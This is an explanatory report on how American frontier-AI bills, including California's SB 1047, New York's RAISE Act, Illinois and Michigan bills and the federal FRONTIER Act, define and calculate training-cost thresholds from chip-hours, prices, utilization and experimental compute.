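# Statutory rules for calculating the training cost of an AI model

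## What is being calculated and the basic formula

A training-cost threshold is the dollar amount of training cost above which a bill's duties apply to an AI model or its developer. Several American bills set one, most often at $100 million. The two best known are California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025. Neither text is in force. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted use computing operations and company revenue instead. New York's final text takes its definition of a covered model from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Training-cost thresholds remain in pending bills, including a 2026 federal bill that counts what the developer actually spent.

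SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act count only the compute cost, meaning the price of the computing used in training. This is much narrower than the full cost of developing a model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47 to 64%, and energy 2 to 6%. A developer could therefore spend well over $100 million on a model and still have a compute cost below $100 million.

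### What training consumes

A language model is a file of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. In training, a program feeds text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word fragment (a token) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. This process consists of arithmetic, and each arithmetic step is called an operation.

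The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give a rule of thumb for many language models: operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. In one of the Commission's examples, a small model with 600 million parameters is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The threshold in many American bills, 10^26 operations, is about 770 times larger. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about that many.

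The 10^26 figure in these bills is always a total number of operations, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the operations used in training to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, a chip's operations per second are the car's speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because lawyers and journalists often write "FLOPs" for the total, while chip makers write "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second.

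Developers do this arithmetic on specialized AI chips, using tens of thousands at once for a large model. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so ten thousand chips running day and night for 30 days make 7.2 million chip-hours. Cloud companies quote their prices per chip-hour, so the cost calculation uses that unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip to train Grok 4.

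### How developers get chips

Some developers rent chips from a cloud company, which owns the data center and bills by the chip-hour, so the developer has an invoice to show an auditor. Others buy and run their own chips, as xAI did when it trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its supercomputer in Memphis. Others form partnerships, in which a cloud company builds or reserves a site for one developer and has sometimes also invested in that developer. Epoch AI places one of OpenAI's training runs at a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of when it compiled its key findings was an Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion.

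Cottier and colleagues note that frontier developers usually either own their training hardware or rent it under private agreements, the terms of which are mostly undisclosed. The largest developers are therefore the least likely to have paid the price on a cloud company's website. Most disputes over cost rules start from this gap between listed and actual prices.

### The formula

Compute cost is a product of two numbers:

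compute cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues use this formula for their estimates from cloud prices, and Epoch AI uses it for Grok 4. Epoch AI multiplies 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour and gets $490 million. It also got $490 million with a second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, takes the share that fell within the training run and adds the cost of electricity. The agreement supports the price estimate but not the number of chip-hours, which both methods share and which Epoch AI derived from xAI's often vague public statements.

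The cloud rental price per chip-hour covers the chip, the server around it, the network that joins the servers, the electricity and the cloud company's margin, so an auditor who starts from that price should not add a power bill. With purchased hardware, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and count only the chips. Cottier and colleagues found that AI chips made up on average only 44% of the hardware and energy cost of training, while the rest of the server made up 29% and the networking between servers 17%.

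The developer should take chip-hours from usage logs wherever logs exist. Every large cluster runs scheduling software that records which chips each job held and for how long. For each stretch of the run in which the number of chips stayed constant, the developer multiplies that number by the hours, then adds up the results. If the run used two kinds of chip, the developer lists each kind separately because each has its own price. The total should include time that the chips spent waiting or restarting after a fault, since a cloud company would have charged for it.

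Outsiders rarely have the logs, so their estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI estimated that the OpenAI run in Arizona used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low figures together gives 86 million chip-hours and multiplying the high ones gives 396 million, a more than fourfold range even before a price is applied.

### From operations to chip-hours

Sometimes the starting point is a number of operations, either because the developer has published one or because training has not begun and there is nothing to log. The conversion is:

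chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The European Commission's guidelines use a rearranged version of the formula to calculate operations from hardware use: operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

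An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that has long been standard for training. At 40% utilization it achieves about 396 trillion, which is 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A training run of exactly 10^26 operations therefore takes 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. The compute cost reaches $100 million when a chip-hour costs $1.42.

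The figure 1.42 appears twice because $100 million for 10^26 operations works out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. The break-even hourly price of a chip, in dollars, is therefore the number of operations it performs in an hour divided by 10^18. This makes it quick to test other assumptions.

| Arithmetic | Utilization | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Price at which cost reaches $100 million |
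|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 94 million | $1.07 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | $1.42 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 56 million | $1.78 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 47 million | $2.14 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | $2.85 |
| 8-bit | 50% | 28 million | $3.56 |

The lower half of the table assumes that the chips store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, which is less precise but faster. NVIDIA (2022) states that this doubles the H100's throughput, so the hours halve and the break-even price doubles. At $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI treats as the general industry price for an H100, the 16-bit run at 40% utilization costs $140 million and the 8-bit run costs $70 million. Only the 16-bit run exceeds a $100 million threshold, although both perform the same number of operations. An operations threshold would treat the two runs the same, because the European Commission tells developers to count every operation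 equally whatever its precision. Real runs tend to fall between these two cases, since the H100 can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic from one layer of the model to the next.

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists peak speeds of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit. According to a footnote, these speeds assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of the work when enough of the model's numbers are zero, and the speeds without it are half as high. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the correct figures are 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion. A lawyer who takes 1,979 from the 16-bit row will halve the calculated cost of the run. The datasheet also lists 989, but for a different format (TF32) and with sparsity assumed. All of these figures are for the SXM version of the chip. The PCIe version, which plugs into a standard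 server slot, reaches about 757 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and the same run would need 92 million chip-hours on it.

Utilization is the least reliable number in the conversion because it isn't in the chip's specification and varies from run to run. The European Commission assumes 50% in its H100 example, where a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours used about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A standard assumption can be far off, as in the case of Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that this run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which over 246 million chip-hours implies 57% of the 16-bit peak, or 29% of the 8-bit peak. Someone who knew only the number of operations and assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would calculate 351 million chip-hours and, at $2 each, a cost of $702 million instead of $490 million.

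To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The European Commission lets developers leave these repeated operations out of the operation count. The chips still spend time on them, so a developer who leaves them out must use a utilization figure that also excludes them, or the calculated chip-hours will be too low.

For its own purposes, the Commission accepts an estimate of operations that is accurate to within 30%. For the 16-bit run at $2 per chip-hour, that margin allows a cost estimate anywhere from $98 million to $183 million.

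### Why a dollar figure, and what a rule must settle

SB 1047 originally had only an operations test. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced the $100 million test at a public event in 2024, and Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him explaining, "We're not looking to cover startups". The second test hardly seemed to change anything at the time, since the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million and Wiener's office said that such a model would cost more than that. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can reach a fixed number of operations, and the dollar test keeps them exempt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also assured startups that only the legislature could change the amount. It noted, however, that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved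 dangerous, the bill would not cover them until the legislature acted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would avoid this by letting either test trigger the duties by itself, partly because developers can trade money against computing (data from human writers is expensive but takes no computing, and machine-generated data is the reverse). That would also give up much of the protection for small companies that Wiener wanted from the dollar test.

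The formula has only two inputs, yet a bill can leave a great deal open about both. A workable rule has to make five choices:

1. Which computing counts. This fixes the chip-hours. The rule may take in only the final training run, or also experiments, abandoned runs and later fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard, and most published estimates cover just the final run of the first and largest stage of training.
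2. Whose computing counts. A threshold can apply to one model or to everything a developer has trained. The original RAISE Act did both, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) sets out: it covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The rule also has to deal with computing that an investor or a sister company supplied.
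3. At what price. A market-price rule uses cloud rental rates, whatever the developer paid. An actual-spending rule uses the amounts that the developer paid or came to owe.
4. On what date. Rental prices move, and a large run lasts for months. With a break-even price of $1.42, a fall of a few cents between the planning of a run and its end can decide whether the bill applies.
5. Who judges the result. It may be the developer, an outside auditor, a state agency or, in the end, a court. Under SB 1047 the developer made the assessment and had to make it reasonably; the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) settles that point, the price and the date in a single clause.

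## What each bill says

At least eight American bills, from five states and Congress, have set a dollar threshold on training cost or development spending. As of December 2026, none of these thresholds is in force.

### The bills and where they stand

California's SB 1047 is the oldest of these bills, and AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. In January 2025, Senator Barry Finegold filed a near copy in Massachusetts. *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* repeats SB 1047's definition of a covered model almost word for word. It contains at least one copying error. California's definition of a derivative model includes copies with later modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", but the Massachusetts text has "related to fine-tuning". Another Massachusetts bill, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence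 Act*, takes its definitions from California's 2025 law instead.

That 2025 law, SB 53, had a cost threshold only in its early versions. Senator Wiener's early version protected whistleblowers at any developer that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing. This definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) and remained after the March 27 amendments, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called it narrow in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener later rewrote the bill, and the new version had no dollar threshold for training, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The bill did gain a revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly's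 *SB 53*. The governor approved the final text, the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, on September 29, 2025.

New York reprints a bill under a new letter each time a committee amends it, and two prints of the RAISE Act have different rules on training cost. The governor signed Print B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The Senate's earlier Print A counted more computing toward the cost and treated distilled models differently.

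Representative Daniel Didech introduced Illinois HB 3506 in February 2025. AGORA's *Illinois HB 3506 (AI Safety and Security Protocol Act)* (2025) contains the original text and lists the bill as proposed. Didech filed two amendments that each replace the whole text. The first, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), is dated March 18 and introduced a new cost test. The second, filed on April 8, keeps that test unchanged. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, is a separate bill. Illinois enacted neither bill's approach, and its 2026 law uses computing operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

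Michigan's HB 4668, the *artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act*, went to the House Judiciary Committee on June 24, 2025, the day it was introduced.

The newest bill is the federal FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

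The Massachusetts, Michigan and federal bills and HB 3506 all belong to two-year sessions that end by mid-January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

Minnesota's SF 4509 shares the name RAISE Act with the New York law, so it turns up in searches for that law, but it does not define cost. The Minnesota Legislature's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2026) defines a developer as anyone who "has trained at least one artificial intelligence model", which would include a student who trained one on a laptop. The last action listed in the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4509* (2026) is the addition of an author on April 7, 2026.

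### Was New York's definition ever in force?

Print B came closer to taking effect than any other cost rule. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) give the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025. She and legislators negotiated a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that revises an act the governor has just signed. The amendment passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. It replaced the cost test with one based on operations and revenue.

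The last section of print B makes the act effective "on the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law". Not counting the day of signing, the ninetieth day was March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, on March 27. If the amendment was not retroactive, the definition of compute cost was in effect in New York from March 19 through March 26.

Whether it really was depends on the amendment's effective-date clause. New York chapter amendments often take effect as though they had been part of the original act, and if this one does, it cancels the eight days. Pozza and colleagues give January 1, 2027 as the RAISE Act's effective date, which suggests that no version has yet bound anyone. The answer could matter only to a company that deployed a frontier model or had a safety incident during those eight days, because Print B's main duties apply before deployment and its others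 apply after an incident.

### The wording side by side

The table sorts the operative words by the five choices drafters of a cost rule have to make. "Not stated" means that the definition itself does not address that choice.

| Bill | Which computing | Whose computing, and how much | Price | Date | Who judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047; Massachusetts copy | Computing the model was "trained using" | One model: over 10^26 operations and over $100M | "average market prices of cloud compute" | "at the start of training" | "reasonably assessed by the developer" | Vetoed 2024; copy filed January 2025 |
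| California SB 53, March 2025 | Computing used for a model the developer "has trained" | One model: at least $100M | "prevailing market prices of cloud compute" | Not stated | Not stated | Enacted September 2025 without the cost test |
| New York RAISE, print A | "used in training a model" | One model: over 10^26 operations and over $100M. Developer: over $100M "in aggregate" | "average published market prices of cloud compute", U.S. only | When training starts | "the person doing the training" | Replaced by print B |
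| New York RAISE, print B | "used in the final training run" | As print A, plus a $5M minimum for distilled models | As print A | As print A | As print A | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 |
| Illinois HB 3506, as introduced | Computing used for a model the developer "has trained" | One model: at least $100M | "prevailing market prices of cloud computing" | Not stated | Not stated | Introduced February 2025 |
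| Illinois HB 3506, amendments 1 and 2 | Computing used for models the developer has "developed" | One model: at least $5M. Developer: at least $100M in 12 months | "prevailing market prices" for the $5M; "average cost of an equivalent amount" for the $100M | When training "commences" for the $5M; when the power "was used" for the $100M | Not stated | Filed March and April 2025 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | As the Illinois amendments | As the Illinois amendments | "prevailing market prices of cloud computing in the United States" | When the power "was used" | Not stated | In House Judiciary Committee, June 2025 |
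| Illinois SB 3444 | "compute cost", undefined | One model: over 10^26 operations or over $100M | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Proposed |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation" | Developer and affiliates: at least $1B in 36 months, plus revenue | "amounts paid or incurred" | Tested on the first day of each month | Not stated | In House committee, July 2026 |

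Only SB 1047, the bill copied from it and the RAISE Act specify all five choices. Each of the other bills leaves at least one choice to whoever first applies the bill.

### Cost and operations together

SB 1047 and RAISE cover a model only if its training takes more than 10^26 operations and that computing costs more than $100 million.

Under AGORA's text of SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency was to reset the operations threshold every year by regulation from 2027, but it could not have changed the $100 million threshold. That amount would have changed only with California's consumer price index, starting in 2026. If the agency had lowered the operations threshold to 10^25, the dollar threshold would still have excluded nearly all the newly eligible models, because a run of that size costs about $14 million on H100 chips at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Inflation of 3% a year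 would raise $100 million to $134 million after ten years. If computing also became cheaper over that decade, both changes would increase the amount of computing a developer could use without being covered. The Massachusetts copy adjusts for inflation with Boston's price index, and the RAISE Act has no inflation adjustment.

SB 1047 also covers a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. The dollar test has almost no effect here, because the drafters set the operations threshold for fine-tuning at 30% of the main threshold but the cost threshold at only 10%. On H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, 3 × 10^25 operations take 21 million chip-hours, which cost more than $10 million at any price above 47 cents per chip-hour. In 8-bit arithmetic, the break-even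 price is 95 cents.

These bills also differ in when the developer has to know a model's training cost. Several of SB 1047's duties would have applied before training began, when there are no logs, so the developer would have had to forecast how many chip-hours the run would take. Cloud companies and others operating large computing clusters would also have had to consider training cost, because the bill required them to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model and assess whether those customers intended to train one. Print A of RAISE similarly required a company to write a safety protocol before training a model that would make it a large developer. Print B dropped this rule, and its duties begin before deployment, by which time the developer can count the chip-hours it used.

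### New York's aggregate test

The RAISE Act imposes duties on a "large developer", meaning one that has a frontier model and has "spent" a total of over $100 million on training such models.

For an ordinary model, the aggregate test adds almost no further requirement. Such a model is a frontier model only if its own compute cost exceeds $100 million, so a developer meets the aggregate test with its first frontier model. There might be a narrow exception for a developer that paid much less than the market price on which compute cost is based, because the test refers to what the developer "spent".

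The total does matter for distilled models. Under print B, a model distilled from a frontier model is also a frontier model if its compute cost exceeds $5 million, even if the original belongs to another company. A startup that spends $8 million on distilling a competitor's model has therefore trained a frontier model, but it has no duties as a large developer until its total passes $100 million, which would take 13 such models. Without the aggregate test, it would have those duties after the first model.

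Print A used the $5 million differently. The New York State Senate's earlier text treated every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however cheap, and required a large developer to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million. The change affects two kinds of company:

- A developer with a $140 million model and a $2 million distilled version of it is a large developer under both prints. Print A requires a safety protocol before it deploys either model. Print B requires one only for the $140 million model.
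- A company with one distilled model that cost $6 million and fifty that cost $2 million each has a total of $106 million under print A, which makes it a large developer. Under print B only the $6 million counts.

Under both prints, if a developer sells all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and keeps none, the buyer becomes the large developer, even if the buyer has never trained a model. Universities are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research.

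### Cost alone, and cost or operations

The March 2025 version of SB 53 and the original HB 3506 set no minimum number of operations. They cover a developer once it has trained a single foundation model, a broadly trained model that suits many uses, with computing worth at least $100 million. This rule includes expensive runs of fewer than 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 would have excluded whatever they cost. For example, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization takes 47 million H100 chip-hours, which cost $100 million at about $2.14 per chip-hour.

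Without an operations test, the threshold in these two bills depends entirely on price, yet they give the least detail about it. Neither specifies a pricing date or who makes the assessment. This was a particular weakness in SB 53 because the threshold determined which employees had whistleblower protection under the bill. An engineer who wanted to report a danger would have needed to know whether the employer had ever trained a $100 million model, and few employees see both the chip-hours and the prices.

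SB 3444 joins the tests with "or", so meeting either one is enough. At $2 per chip-hour, an 8-bit run slightly above 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and is covered, though it would not be under SB 1047 or RAISE. The wide definition fits the bill's purpose, since developers benefit from being covered. The Illinois bill protects them from liability for mass deaths, serious injuries or billion-dollar damage if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

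This reverses the usual incentive. Under SB 1047, a developer would try to keep its compute cost below $100 million by choosing a low price or leaving out computing that might not count. A developer that wanted SB 3444's protection for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would try to get the cost above $100 million. SB 3444 does not define "compute cost", so the developer could argue for counting experiments and failed runs and for using list prices. A court might borrow New York's definition, since SB 3444 uses the same term and similar language elsewhere, but the Illinois bill does not require it to.

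### One $5 million model and $100 million in a year

The Illinois amendments and Michigan's HB 4668 also drop the operations test, but they split the cost test in two. The developer must have made at least one foundation model with $5 million or more of computing, and must have used at least $100 million of computing on foundation models in the preceding 12 months. Unlike New York's, this aggregate test affects which developers are covered, because no single model has to come near $100 million. For example, a developer that used $9 million of computing on each of twelve foundation models in that period would meet both tests.

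The $5 million test has a narrower purpose, which is to exclude a company that trains hundreds of small models but no large ones. It has no time limit. The 12-month test does, so a developer that trained a $140 million model two years ago and has trained little since is not covered. The original HB 3506 would have covered that developer permanently, because it required only that a developer "has trained" such a model.

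The phrase "within the immediately preceding 12 months, developed" is ambiguous when a project lasts more than a year. It could mean that the computing must fall within the 12 months, or only that the developer must have finished the model within them. Suppose a developer spreads $140 million of computing evenly over 18 months. Any 12 of those months contain about $93 million, so under the first reading the developer is never covered. Under the second, the whole $140 million counts. The second reading fits the word "developed" better, since a half-trained model is hardly developed, but the first fits better with a rule that prices computing at the time of its use.

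Michigan's bill calculates cost the same way for both the $5 million and the $100 million amounts. The Illinois amendments use prices from one date for the $5 million amount and from another date for the $100 million amount, so a developer could have to price the same chip-hours twice.

### Development spending plus revenue

The FRONTIER Act does not ask what any one model cost. A company first has to be a frontier developer, which means that it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) then sorts frontier developers by size, counting affiliates and looking back over 36 months:

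| Tier | AI-related development expenditures | Gross revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | At least $1 billion | Over $50 million |
| Very large frontier developer | At least $10 billion | Over $5 billion |

Under the bill, a large frontier developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers would also need assessments by independent verification organizations, which the Commerce Department would license. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", but a developer must meet both a spending condition and a revenue condition to fall into either tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would belong to neither.

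The spending test is the only one in the group that counts what a developer paid or came to owe, instead of a market price. It also covers much more than compute, including security and evaluation, and the spending need not concern frontier models. If a frontier developer also runs a social network, the cost of developing the software that ranks posts would seem to count, since the definition covers "artificial intelligence" in general. The lower tier, a billion dollars over three years, averages about $333 million a year, which is modest for a company of that kind.

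A developer's tier can change every month, as old spending drops out of the 36-month period and new spending enters it. An Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation, taking into account inflation and changes in the cost of training, but could not lower them. The bill's cross-references need correcting, because the clause on raising the thresholds refers to "subsections (o) and (v)", but the definitions in the introduced text are numbered. O and V are the 15th and 22nd letters of the alphabet, and paragraphs 15 and 22 do contain the two tiers.

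### SB 1047's penalties

SB 1047 also based the maximum fine on the cost of training. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

Since an ordinary covered model had to cost more than $100 million, the penalty limits in California's SB 1047 started at $10 million and $30 million. New York's original RAISE Act sets fixed maximums at the same two amounts, so its penalties match California's for a model just above the threshold and are lower for any model that costs more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, which would put SB 1047's limits at $49 million and $147 million. New York's final law reduced the state's maximums to $1 million and $3 million, as Pozza and colleagues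 report. The Michigan bill and all three versions of HB 3506 set a maximum of $1 million.

Because the maximum fine is a percentage of the training cost, the exact cost matters even for models well above the $100 million threshold. For a $490 million model, lowering the price per chip-hour by a fifth would take almost $10 million off the maximum fine for a first violation. The penalty clause calculates cost slightly differently from the threshold. It uses prices "at the time of training" instead of at the start of training, and it omits the words about the developer's reasonable assessment, which leaves the figure to the Attorney General and the court.

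The phrase "used to train the covered model" is unclear for a fine-tuned model, because it could cover only the fine-tuning or also the original training run. If a company spent $12 million fine-tuning a model that had cost another developer $200 million to train, 10% would be $1.2 million under the first reading and $21.2 million under the second.

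## Which computing counts: final runs, failed runs and experiments

Developers train many more models than they release. Most are small models used in experiments and then deleted. An experiment might test whether a new source of text helps, or compare two models that differ in a single setting (an ablation). Larger training runs also fail, sometimes after weeks. Counting all this computing, rather than only the run that produced the released model, often makes the cost five to ten times higher.

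### DeepSeek-V3's reported cost

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear cost figure for its language model DeepSeek-V3. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the first and largest stage) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
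| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are consistent with the rest of the paper. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens and training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on its 2,048 chips. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total values the computing at market prices and does not show what DeepSeek spent.

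DeepSeek also states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The same paper reports some of those experiments, including a comparison of 8-bit with 16-bit training. The total also excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from which DeepSeek distilled part of V3's ability. The paper gives no chip-hours for any of this work, so readers cannot calculate the cost of the whole project.

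Print B of New York's RAISE Act counts only the final training run, and DeepSeek's total is close to what that rule would produce. That total is far below $100 million, but it meets the $5 million test in Michigan's HB 4668 at any price above about $1.79 per chip-hour. The experiments DeepSeek left out of its total could determine whether it also met Michigan's 12-month test.

### How much computing goes to experiments

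*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the most recent figures for commercial developers. It compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

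The spending totals for the Chinese companies are reliable, but the cost of their final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu converted operations to dollars by assuming utilization of mostly 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, whose training cost they could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services that it bought from others, so the true share of its spending that went to final runs is probably lower than 12.3%.

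Two research teams have counted chip-hours directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the count for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, and the final runs took the remaining 17.8%. Development accounted for 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. An earlier study of simpler Olmo models had found that development took about half of the total. The share rose because Olmo 3 has more training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

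Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, used the lowest share of its computing for final runs. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, who had access to Kyutai's training logs, found in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) that final runs took less than 4% of the project's computing. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%.

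The table applies each share to DeepSeek-V3 to show how large its total might have been. The last column gives the final-run cost at which the whole project would reach $100 million.

| Source of the share | Final runs' share | DeepSeek-V3 with all experiments | Final run at which the project reaches $100M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $25 million | $22.6 million |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | $31 million | $17.8 million |
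| Z.ai | 12.3% | $45 million | $12.3 million |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $58 million | $9.6 million |
| Moshi | Under 4% | Over $139 million | Under $4 million |

The company figures include research that never led to a model, so they overstate the experiments behind any single release. The Moshi ratio is probably too extreme for DeepSeek-V3, because Moshi was a new kind of system. Developing Kyutai's main speech model took about 40 times the computing of its final pre-training and post-training runs, compared with about 6.5 times for the more conventional text model inside Moshi. If a legislature accounted for experiments by multiplying the final run by a fixed number, it would therefore overstate the cost of routine projects or understate the cost of novel ones.

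These are shares of money or chip-hours, and shares of operations would differ. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently, with more waiting and more crashes, so a dollar buys fewer operations in experiments than in a final run. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the gap would be wider in operations, but the lower utilization in experiments makes it narrower. Adding experiments would therefore raise the total in a cost test by a larger percentage than in an operations test.

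### From "training a model" to "the final training run"

The New York State Senate narrowed the RAISE Act's definition of compute cost from computing "used in training a model" in print A to computing "used in the final training run" in print B. The change matters most when a large run fails. Suppose a developer abandons a run after spending $80 million, then starts again and spends $90 million on the run that produces the model. Under print A, the state could argue that training the model cost $170 million. Under print B, the cost is $90 million, and the developer has no frontier model. The change also affects the developer's $100 million total, which is a sum of compute costs.

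The operations test keeps the words "trained using" in both prints and does not mention a final run. Under Print B, an abandoned run could therefore count toward the operations but not toward the dollars. This would affect a final run that costs more than $100 million but uses slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

But Print A was probably narrower than it looks. The New York State Senate's definition of "deploy" excludes "training or developing" a frontier model and evaluating one. Courts usually assume that a legislature uses different words for different things, so "training" should cover less than "developing", and neither should automatically include evaluation. Experiments on other, smaller models fit "developing" better than "training".

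SB 1047's phrase "trained using" raises the same doubt, though it seems to exclude experiments. The phrase describes a quantity of computing power, and the computing in an experiment trained some other model. The bill also uses prices "at the start of training", which fits a run with one starting date better than tests spread over a year. A state lawyer could still argue that a developer trains a model using everything it learned from its experiments.

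Whether a company is a large developer under Michigan's bill depends on what it "has developed" with a certain amount of computing power. In ordinary English, developing a product includes making prototypes. But the bill complicates that reading because it too lists "developing" and "evaluating" separately when it defines deployment. The federal FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by explicitly counting spending on both development and evaluation.

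The table shows the most likely result for each kind of work, in the order in which a developer does it.

| Work | RAISE print B | RAISE print A and SB 1047 | Michigan HB 4668 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Data filtering and synthetic data | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Abandoned full-size run | No | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
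| Part of the final run discarded after a restart | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Rest of the final run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation during the run | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Evaluation after the run | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

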